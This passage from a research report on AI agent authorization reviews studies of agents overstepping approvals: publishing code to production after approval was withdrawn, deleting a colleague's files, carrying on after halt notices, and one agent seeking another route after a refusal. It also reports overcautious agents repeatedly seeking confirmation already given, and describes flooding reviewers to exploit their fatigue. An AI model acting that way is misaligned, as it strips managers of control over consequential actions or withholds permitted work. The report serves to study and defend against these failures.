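Readers would therefore be unwise to treat a statement as a sincere account of the agent's motives. But the entry number, the version, the server and the time of the look-up are still useful, because someone else can confirm them. If entry 4817 covers the staging install, it doesn't much matter whether the agent acted because of the entry or because it wanted to finish by noon. If no such entry exists, a persuasive explanation shouldn't substitute for one.

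### Whether people read what they approve

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a newer figure of 97%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" again and again stop paying close attention.

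A test with dangerous commands is more revealing. Human testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software blog that summarised Anthropic's August data. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

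Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and many rejections may concern the software's design rather than its safety.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve unrequested actions in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

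One group approved or denied each action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had flagged. A third group chose in advance how to handle four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
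| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The automated reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions and spared people eight other prompts, but people still approved nearly half of the actions it flagged. People with standing rules did worst, mainly because 81% of their rules were set to "ask", which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

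These approvals are hard to interpret. A user who understands a prompt and says yes has granted the authority the agent lacked, and someone who buys the $12 travel insurance may want it. But only about three-quarters of the outcomes matched what participants had said beforehand they would want, so participants probably gave some approvals without careful thought. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison with that group less reliable.

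The prompts in this study described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and didn't recommend an answer. A full authority statement would also include "you did not ask for this" when that was true. That line might have changed some decisions, but the study didn't compare prompts with and without it.

There is some evidence that users' beliefs about what a task needs affect what they approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide what data to share with an assistant. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an honest statement could help people refuse and that a confident false one could do real damage. *The 2026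 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks of this kind, in which harmless-looking summaries would be used to win a reviewer's approval.

Wu and colleagues also trained a system that predicted participants' decisions with 85% accuracy. Such a system could reduce prompts, but its output is a guess about what the user would say. An agent shouldn't cite that guess as permission, especially since 97% of participants shared data that wasn't necessary for a task at least once.

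When and how an agent states its authority also matters. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected it. Plan-based strategies reduced the number of problematic actions, but did not improve people's interventions as much. Interviews and comments suggested that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment. This suggests that the release agent should state its authority just before the install and put the unresolved question about the test data where the manager will see it.

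People also need evidence that could prove the agent wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants who oversaw agents' work ran tests and inspected the output, but their checks often could not have exposed the hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success varied widely. A manager can check an agent's claim of authority if it links to the approval, whereas "I have verified my authority" only offers reassurance.

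Even with a good statement, an approver has a lot to keep in mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what they must track, including the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions, and argues that current interfaces don't support this. More requests make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many requests can reduce safety, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer. The release agent should save its requests for decisions only the manager can make.

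### Statements that software can compare

Software can compare every statement with the record without getting tired. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes one format for these statements. Sato submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but it is a draft by one author, not a standard. Such drafts last at most six months, and the latest version expires on 30 December 2026 unless a new one replaces it.

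Under the proposal, an agent submits a declaration with each request to act. The declaration must include the action, the goal, the credential that authorises the action, the type of reasoning behind it, the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and whether a person should decide. A separate program records the declaration in a tamper-evident log, then decides whether to allow the action. The agent therefore can't invent its account afterwards, as the PocketOS agent may have done in its "confession".

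The program then compares the declared action with the one the agent took, and reports any difference to a person. This would catch an agent that declared a staging install and carried out a production one, but not an agent that declared a production install because it thought the approval covered both servers.

The reasoning fields are weaker. In an earlier version of the draft, which has fuller definitions, Sato notes that the agent reports its own confidence and that nothing verifies it. One sample rule in that version allows a payment only if the agent labels its reason "instruction" rather than, say, "inference". But an agent that has misread its instructions would also choose "instruction" in good faith. The latest version has a more useful optional field, a link to the document that governs the task. If the declaration includes this link, the program must look up the document and reject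 any action outside it. This check works even when the agent is wrong about its authority, provided that the document contains the limit.

### Claims of authority made to outsiders

Sometimes the reader works for another company and can't see the authority record. Agency law protects people in this situation. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, someone who makes a contract on a principal's behalf impliedly warrants to the other side that she has the power to bind the principal. If she doesn't, she may owe damages, including the benefit the other side expected from the deal, even if she honestly believed she was authorised. She isn't liable if the principal ratifies the contract, if she gave notice that she was making no such warranty, or if the other side knew she lacked authority.

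The rule wouldn't deter an AI agent, but it puts the risk on the party that claims the authority. A company whose agents deal with suppliers could accept the same responsibility by contract. The exception for giving notice resembles the last part of a good authority statement. If the release agent orders a larger server and tells the hosting provider that nobody has approved the cost yet, the provider knows to wait.

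Alternatively, the agent could send a number expressing its confidence that it is authorised. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that such a score loses its meaning outside the company. The recipient can't see the conversation behind it, and sending the conversation would expose private information. They consider a bare score worse than none if the recipient trusts it, because it looks like verified data. A signed copy of the approval would be better, since the recipient can verify who issued it and what limits it sets.

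### When to ask, narrow the action or stop

Bhatia and Neuman separate the question of whether an agent's proposed action follows the rules from the question of whether the user really wants it. Software can verify that an action follows rules such as a spending limit or a list of permitted files. It can only estimate what the user wants, because nobody can observe intention directly, and later feedback may show only that the user tolerated the result. They recommend reporting the two answers separately and requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse.

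Separating the answers is sensible, but a statement such as "70% likely to be what you meant" would not help the manager much. Models are poor at estimating their own confidence, and Bhatia and Neuman accept that designers have no reliable way to calibrate this number. The agent would do better to state its specific doubt, such as "I don't know whether 'release' includes production." Authority is also easier to settle than intention because it depends on what the principal has communicated rather than on everything in her mind, so if the manager answers "staging only", she has set the limit.

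Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe three reasons for an agent to pause. A necessary detail may be missing, the agent may be unable to confirm a fact it relies on, or the action may need an approval that nobody has given. Each calls for a different response, and an agent can also narrow an action to the part its approval covers:

| Situation | Response | Release agent's case |
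|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | Ask for that detail | The manager wrote "release it" when two versions were ready |
| A fact is unconfirmed | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if it fails | The test results haven't loaded |
| The approval covers part of the action | Do that part and report the rest | The request names both servers, but the approval names only staging |
| The action needs a decision nobody has made | Prepare it, state its effects and ask | The installation would wipe another team's data |
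| The record forbids the action | Stop and report | The agent is about to install 2.4 on production |

Narrowing works only if the parts can be separated. If version 2.4 can't run without the database change, the agent can't leave the change out and has to ask. The person who answers should also have more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for a simple confirmation or hand the action back so a person can change its details.

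Instructing an agent to pause does not reliably produce this behaviour. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a detail, a confirmed fact or an approval. The other 24 supplied what was missing, so the correct choice was to proceed. The researchers ran the models with no safety instruction, with an instruction to pause when something was missing, or with a program that checked each tool call before it ran. The program looked for missing fields, tried to confirm the facts and used a separate model to judge whether the user had explicitly approved the action.

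| Model | No instruction | Instruction to pause | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 19 of 24 | 83%, 1 of 24 | 90%, 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 7 of 24 | 76%, 2 of 24 | 90%, 19 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 11 of 24 | 82%, 15 of 24 | 91%, 22 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 22 of 24 | 63%, 20 of 24 | 88%, 18 of 24 |

Each cell gives the share of unready tasks in which the agent paused or the program blocked it, followed by the number of authorised tasks completed. With the instruction, GPT-4o stopped far more often when it should have, but completed only one authorised task. Like the two Claude models, it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The enforced check improved both results for most models, although Llama completed four fewer authorised tasks.

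The test is small, and several of the models tested are now old. With only 24 authorised tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. The program also checked for explicit approval, so the results don't show how it would treat implied authority, such as restarting the staging web server as part of an installation. If a company required explicit approval for every such step, the manager would soon be approving requests without reading them.

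Stopping a task partway can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification, and a security program correctly ends the process. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is lost, and nobody let the user choose between giving up some privacy and losing the money. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a recovery action, such as a cancellation, to the permission.

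An agent can avoid some of these losses by asking earlier. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the principal overstepped less often, but asking can prevent a mistake only if the agent does it in time. Before paying the deposit, the assistant could find out which documents the agency will require and whether the user is willing to share them. The release agent should ask about the test data before it takes the staging server offline, when the manager can still say no without leaving the other team with a half-finished installation.

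## When authority changes between the check and the action

An authority check can be correct and still be out of date when the agent acts. Suppose the release agent reads its approval at 2:10 p.m., finds it active, and spends the next twenty minutes building version 2.4 and running the tests. At 2:20 the manager withdraws the approval because another team needs the staging server. At 2:30 the agent installs the new version. The agent's unchanged belief about its authority became an over-claim when the manager withdrew the approval.

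Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and Unix has had a well-known example for decades. Some Unix programs run with more power than the people who start them. A printing program might have the administrator's power, but it should print only files that its user may read. The program can call `access()` to find out whether the user may read a file, then call `open()` to open it. Between the two calls, the user can replace the file with a link to a private one, and the program will open the private file even though `access()` checked the original. According to the Linux manual's *access(2)* page, using `access()` this way "creates a security hole" and programmers should avoid it.

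A safer method, from the same page, is for the program to take on the user's identity temporarily and then open the file. This resembles the command to "switch hats" in Hardy's story of the compiler, and it works because the operating system checks the user's rights as it opens the file. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems gives more general advice, which Arch Linux reproduces. A program should attempt the action and handle a refusal, because the answer to any earlier check is out of date by the time the program acts on it. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proved that no portable and fully reliable fix exists without changing the system calls.

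Saltzer and Schroeder, quoted on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), wrote that designers should be sceptical of plans to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and that any change in authority must update the remembered results. An agent's conversation is full of remembered results, and usually nothing updates them. In Unix, the gap between check and action lasts a fraction of a second, and someone has to exploit it deliberately. An agent may work for hours between reading an approval and using it, so the error can happen just because a manager changes her mind in that time.

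### Whether agents notice that their authority has gone

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when they lose their authority partway through a task. Each of the 18 tasks required an agent to read records, prepare a lasting change to a service and then make it. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. After the agent first prepared or wrote a change, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as the version of the record.

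In one condition, the agent received no signal. In another, it received a factual notice of the change in authority along with the result of the preparation. In a third, it could query a status tool at any time but was not told to. Each model had 36 runs in each condition, on services that did not check authority themselves. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change.

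| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Queried status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

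Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, which also catches harmless security work, blocked 107 of Fable's 288 runs. It blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others. Fable's figures therefore cover a selected set of tasks and can't fairly be compared directly with the other models' figures.

The results without a signal look worse than they are because in 22 of the 36 runs, no tool available to the agent could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would exceed its authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authority in 8 of those runs, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

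Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. They worked less well for Qwen, but 12 of its 15 remaining failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs in which nothing changed, so the improvement doesn't come from a general tendency not to act.

The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it in nearly every run and almost stopped making unauthorised changes, while Sonnet queried it in a third of its runs and improved only slightly. For both models, the number of runs with an unauthorised change (2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 24 for Sonnet once two unfinished tasks are included) equals the number of runs without a query. This is consistent with every query preventing an unauthorised change, though the totals alone can't prove it. Queries were less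 reliable for the other models. At least three of Gemma's runs and four of Fable's included both a query and an unauthorised change, so the agent either disregarded the answer or asked too late.

In a simpler test, the models saw a validation result and then had to commit or abort without looking anything up. GPT-5.6 Sol committed in only 4 of the 215 cases in which the result showed a problem, and Sonnet in none. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 cases in which nothing was wrong, saying that it needed to validate the facts again. Qwen committed in nearly every case, including 207 of the 215 with a problem.

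### Good code, published without approval

Agents that check their authority in one kind of task don't reliably check it in another. Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then test the fix and publish it. The release instructions named a command for checking the approval's status and required the agent to publish to a separately approved staging area if it lost its approval for production. In some runs, the owner withdrew the production approval without telling the agent, after the agent had read it.

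When the publishing service checked only that the code repository had not changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production without authority in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the approval, it refused every such attempt. In those runs, none of the three models ran the status command before first trying to publish. GPT-5.6 Sol had queried a status tool in 34 of 36 of the shorter tasks, so it was capable of the check and willing to make it. One possible reason for the difference is that a command mentioned in release instructions is easier to overlook during a long coding job than a tool in the agent's list. (Gemma and Qwen rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs show little.)

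All the code that the three models published passed its tests, including the code they had no authority to publish, so the finished work alone would not have shown when the agents had exceeded their authority.

Some benchmarks score agents only on the final state of the database. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from one of these, τ-bench, including a return and a cancellation, and added a requirement that the customer's account have an approval. He withdrew the approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every one of those runs full credit. When the models learned of the withdrawal and correctly stopped, they scored nothing. The benchmark's designers made no mistake, since the approval was not part of the original tasks, but a company that chose an agent by such scores would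 favour one that acts even after approval is withdrawn.

### Confirming authority at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change confirm, as the change takes effect, that one complete and current justification covers exactly that change. For the release agent's installation, the manager's approval must still be in force, and the package must be the build she approved. Any required earlier step, such as saving the other team's test data, must be finished. The request must match the approved version and server, and the job must not have been cancelled.

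The facts a server checks must all belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves build 7 of version 2.4. The developers then produce build 8, and her deputy approves it but withdraws the approval an hour later. A server could check separately whether a live approval exists and whether some approval names the current build. Both checks would pass, even though no live approval covers build 8. If the manager withdraws an approval but her deputy has separately approved the same installation, the agent may still proceed. This is another reason to store grants individually, as *ResidualAuth* suggests.

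The service also has to perform the check and the change as one indivisible step, for example by locking the record while it does both. The service then refuses the change if the manager's withdrawal arrives before that step, and if it arrives afterward, the agent had authority when it acted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) includes the same requirement for calls already on their way when a principal withdraws authority. The system must settle their order before they take effect or check them again when they do.

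Seventeen security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code show that these conditions matter outside the laboratory. In five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. In OpenClaw, for example, a user could approve running a script, and if someone then rewrote the script, the agent would run the new version. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed. When a user had approved a plugin at one fixed version, for example, Claude Code could install the newest code on a branch instead. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, so the set is weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

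### Why one last look is not enough

More simply, the agent could look up its approval again just before acting. Santos-Grueiro tested a version in which ordinary software, rather than a model, rechecked the approval. One service held the approval and another held a ticket that the agent was trying to change. Each combination in the table ran 15 times, and its outcome never varied.

| What happened to the approval | Ticket service checks only the ticket's version | Software rechecks both services, then writes | Ticket service consumes a single-use authorisation with the write |
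|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced it before the recheck | Unauthorised change | Refused | Refused |
| Someone withdrew it after the recheck | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change | Refused |
| Another valid approval remained | Authorised change | Authorised change | Authorised change |

The recheck fails in the middle row because the write is still a separate step, as in the Unix example. Santos-Grueiro deliberately placed the withdrawal in the gap between them, so the test shows that the error can happen, not how often. If the release agent rechecks half a second before installing instead of twenty minutes before, the gap is 2,400 times shorter, and the chance that an unrelated withdrawal falls inside it drops roughly in proportion. A late recheck therefore removes most of the risk from ordinary changes of mind, but it protects much less against an attacker who can choose the moment.

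Sometimes an agent can't recheck its authority just before an action. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it and then run the call without giving the model another turn. In 23 runs where the facts changed during that pause, LangChain carried out all 28 pending changes without authority. An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second.

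Other attempts to close the gap from the agent's side have had modest results. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined rewritten prompts, change monitoring, and tools that merge the check with the action. Across 66 tasks, the share of runs with this vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Web pages pose the same problem, because a page can change between an agent's plan and its click. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers have found exploitable cases in ten open-source browser agents.

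The approval service issues the single-use authorisation in the table's last column for one exact change and a short period. The authorisation stays valid for that period even if the manager withdraws the original approval, so a ten-second authorisation can let an action through up to about ten seconds after the withdrawal. A shorter one reduces that risk but may expire before a busy system can use it. The whole exchange took about 50 milliseconds in most of Santos-Grueiro's tests, so speed is rarely a reason to do without it.

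### The case for ignoring the agent's opinion

If the service confirms authority for every action, the agent's own view of its authority may seem unnecessary. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) objects to self-checking on principle. A prompt that tells a model to respect its limits relies on "the same fallible reasoner" to interpret the task and to enforce the limits, so a planted instruction that corrupts the interpretation can also corrupt the enforcement. A fixed rule outside the model gives the same answer every time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, similarly concludes that a system should evaluate each tool call on its own instead of trusting the agent that proposes it. *AGENTCAP* starts from the assumption that the model will not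 enforce policy.

Several experiments support them. Millstone and colleagues put a program between agents and simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The program limited what agents could do and removed protected data from what they received. Failures (forbidden actions or exposures of protected data) fell from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%. Agents fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, but many of the successes without the program had involved a failure. The share of runs that fulfilled the request without a failure rose by about 22 percentage points. The researchers work for Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of the program in production.

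Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models tasks in which the most relevant tool was one they were not allowed to use. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced how often Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool from 68.5% to 11.5%, but the rate for Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 48.5% to 37%. Software that hid the forbidden tools from the models reduced the rate to zero. This test was harsh because the models had to call a tool. In a separate test that let them decline, Haiku called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy.

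Agents may also ignore an order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt notice during a routine server inspection. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a tool's output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up. A program that ended the session when it detected the notice worked in all 120 of its runs.

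These are mostly old or small models, and the stronger ones in Santos-Grueiro's study obeyed nearly every notice. But age can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Mythos 5 kept going after reminders of its scope. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that the service should have the final say over a consequential action whenever someone can write the rule down. That doesn't mean the agent's beliefs stop mattering.

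### Rules that nobody wrote down

A program can enforce only the rules it has. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on another enforcement system, acknowledges that if a policy omits a requirement, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule". How often this matters depends on how much principals leave unsaid.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in their automatic modes, where a second model approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. The 128 tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove stale experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the second model approved.

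Of the 143 actions that exceeded the agents' authority, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its scope, such as whose files the agent could delete. They replayed the recorded actions to test the approving models and reran the tasks from the beginning to see what the agents would propose.

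| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Unauthorised actions approved, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Authorised actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Tasks ending with unauthorised changes, original request | 13 of 128 | 54 of 128 | 24 of 128 |
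| Tasks ending with unauthorised changes, scope stated | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

Stating the scope greatly improved the approving models, but it had an even larger effect on the agents. In 384 new runs, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions. The share of tasks that ended in the right state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. This is the best evidence that an agent that knows its limits proposes fewer bad actions.

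It is weaker evidence for checking, because the agents were given the limits and did not have to look for them. Yang and colleagues also took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. If nobody wrote a rule down, an agent can't look it up and a server can't enforce it. Unlike a server, an agent can notice that "stale files" doesn't specify an owner and ask, but the study did not measure how often agents would do so.

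Moving the decision to a separate model also does not guarantee enforcement. In one replay with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the effects small or reversible. As agents sometimes do, it recognised the limit but set it aside. A more capable model from the same company did worse, missing 82 of 84 unauthorised actions compared with 77 for Codex's reviewer.

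Fixed rules are firmer, but they can also block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call against a formal policy, with a mathematical proof that it applies the policy correctly. In customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, while guarded agents made none, with little loss of completed work. In a set of attack tests, the policy allowed agents only to read. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but agents' success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required write access. The system also can't prevent harm caused by what an agent tells someone. Attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41% of unguarded ones.

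Enforcement also doesn't help an over-cautious agent, but information about permissions and sources sometimes does. In Siu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of authorised requests without this information and 60% with it, though most of the other models gained much less.

### After a refusal

When a service refuses an action, an explanation helps the agent decide what to do next. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later completed after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance, and all five models belonged to the Qwen family. *MetaPermit* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller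 test of 70 attack cases with another model. After refusals with a specific reason, agents completed the user's original task half the time, more often than after generic or silent refusals, and no attack succeeded.

Santos-Grueiro's coding agents recovered even better. Their approval to release to production was revoked without notice, and the service refused the release. The three strongest models then published to the approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. They had not checked their approval beforehand, and did not need to in order to recover, because they learned from the refusal that production was closed and their instructions named an alternative.

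In the 18 service tasks, each model had 108 runs on services that enforced authority. In 42 of these, the agent could recover, for example by reading the new version of a record and preparing the change again. In the other 66, it had lost its authority for good and the only correct response was to stop. Of the 42 recoverable runs, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30, Gemma in 27 and Sonnet in 16. Gemma recovered far more often than Sonnet even though it seldom queried its status, so how often a model checks its status doesn't predict how well it recovers.

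Stopping matters because a service's guarantee covers only actions that pass through it, as both Santos-Grueiro and Millstone and colleagues acknowledge. If the staging server refuses the release agent's installation and the agent mistakes the refusal for a technical fault, it may look for another way in, as the PocketOS agent did. The release agent might then find an administrator's password in an old script. A company can remove many such routes, but it can't be sure of finding them all. An agent that understands that the manager withdrew her approval has no reason to look for another way in.

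## Training agents to check

GPT-5.6 Sol looked up its status in nearly all of Santos-Grueiro's short tasks, but it did not do so before its first attempt to publish code. A company can write a checklist for each kind of task, as Zhao and Lin did, but the writer has to know which rule applies. If developers could train a model to check, the habit might carry over to tasks that nobody prepared for.

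### What developers already ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. Its core is a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users to determine which a model should follow when they conflict. This ranking doesn't determine whether the release manager's instructions covered production.

For that, the model must rely on more general guidance. In a version it has since replaced, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises. The model should weigh these aims against finishing the task quickly and well.

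The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new passage covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which the model should stay open to correction, make errors and risks visible, and not bypass monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in substance and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to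 do in difficult cases.

Most of this guidance calls for restraint and sensible interpretation, not for looking up what the agent is authorized to do. An agent could consider its context carefully by rereading the conversation, but OpenClaw's conversation had probably lost the instruction that mattered. Making risks visible is closer to an authority statement, or at least to the part where the agent admits what it doesn't know.

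In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic comes closer to asking for a look-up. It says Claude should check consequential approvals against other information it has. If another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved. Under that rule, the release agent couldn't rely on the testing agent's "go live". Anthropic also asks Claude to take special care over destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before them.

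Written rules don't guarantee that an agent will check its authority. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests found problems including deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had acknowledged in March that its models did not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the document, contradict it or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons.

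### Writing out the decision before answering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained three small models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, to decide whether a user is authorised before answering. Their method uses permission labels. The system puts the user's labels in the system prompt, where the user can't edit them, and attaches labels to documents and tools. Before it answers, the model writes:

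1. a resource review, which names the labels that the request requires;
2. an identity check, which names the labels that the user holds;
3. a decision on whether the user's labels include all the required ones.

If the release agent worked this way, it might write that the install command needs "production, write", that its user holds "staging, write", and that the two don't match. It would then refuse to run the command.

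The researchers made three kinds of training example by changing the user's labels:

| Example | User's labels | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Everything the request needs | A match, then the answer |
| Mismatched | Genuine labels, but not all the right ones | A mismatch, then a refusal |
| Public | Only a label for outsiders | No permission, then a refusal |

Mismatched examples matter most for agents because the release agent's approval for staging is genuine. The models learned by imitation, reproducing the reasoning and the answer as a single text.

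Li and colleagues tested the models on two sets of exam questions, two sets of questions about documents and a set of smartphone commands. The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. On authorised smartphone commands, they were right 94.5% to 96.1% of the time, within a point of the same models trained without access rules. Their accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower than that baseline on a general-knowledge exam with 57 permission labels. Li and colleagues describe performance as nearly identical, which is fair for the commands but too generous for the exam.

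They also tested the models with prompts designed to make the models break their rules, using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the user held the wrong label, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. The smallest model was weaker against outsiders, giving them the restricted answer 6.5% of the time with no attack and up to 9.1% with one.

In a separate test, the researchers examined whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They took requests that the smallest model would normally have answered and inserted a false finding at one stage, such as a mismatch for a user who held the right label. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%. Changing what Claude Mythos 5 wrote had no such effect.

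But the test only pushed the model from answering towards refusing, and a model that refuses whenever something looks inconsistent would give the same result. The reverse case, in which the model wrongly writes "match" for a user with no permission, is more worrying. If the written decision controls the answer, that one error would be enough to give the user access.

Li and colleagues also plotted the internal activity of one trained model. Authorised and unauthorised requests overlapped before the model reasoned and formed separate clusters afterwards. This separation adds little, because the model had just written down whether the labels matched.

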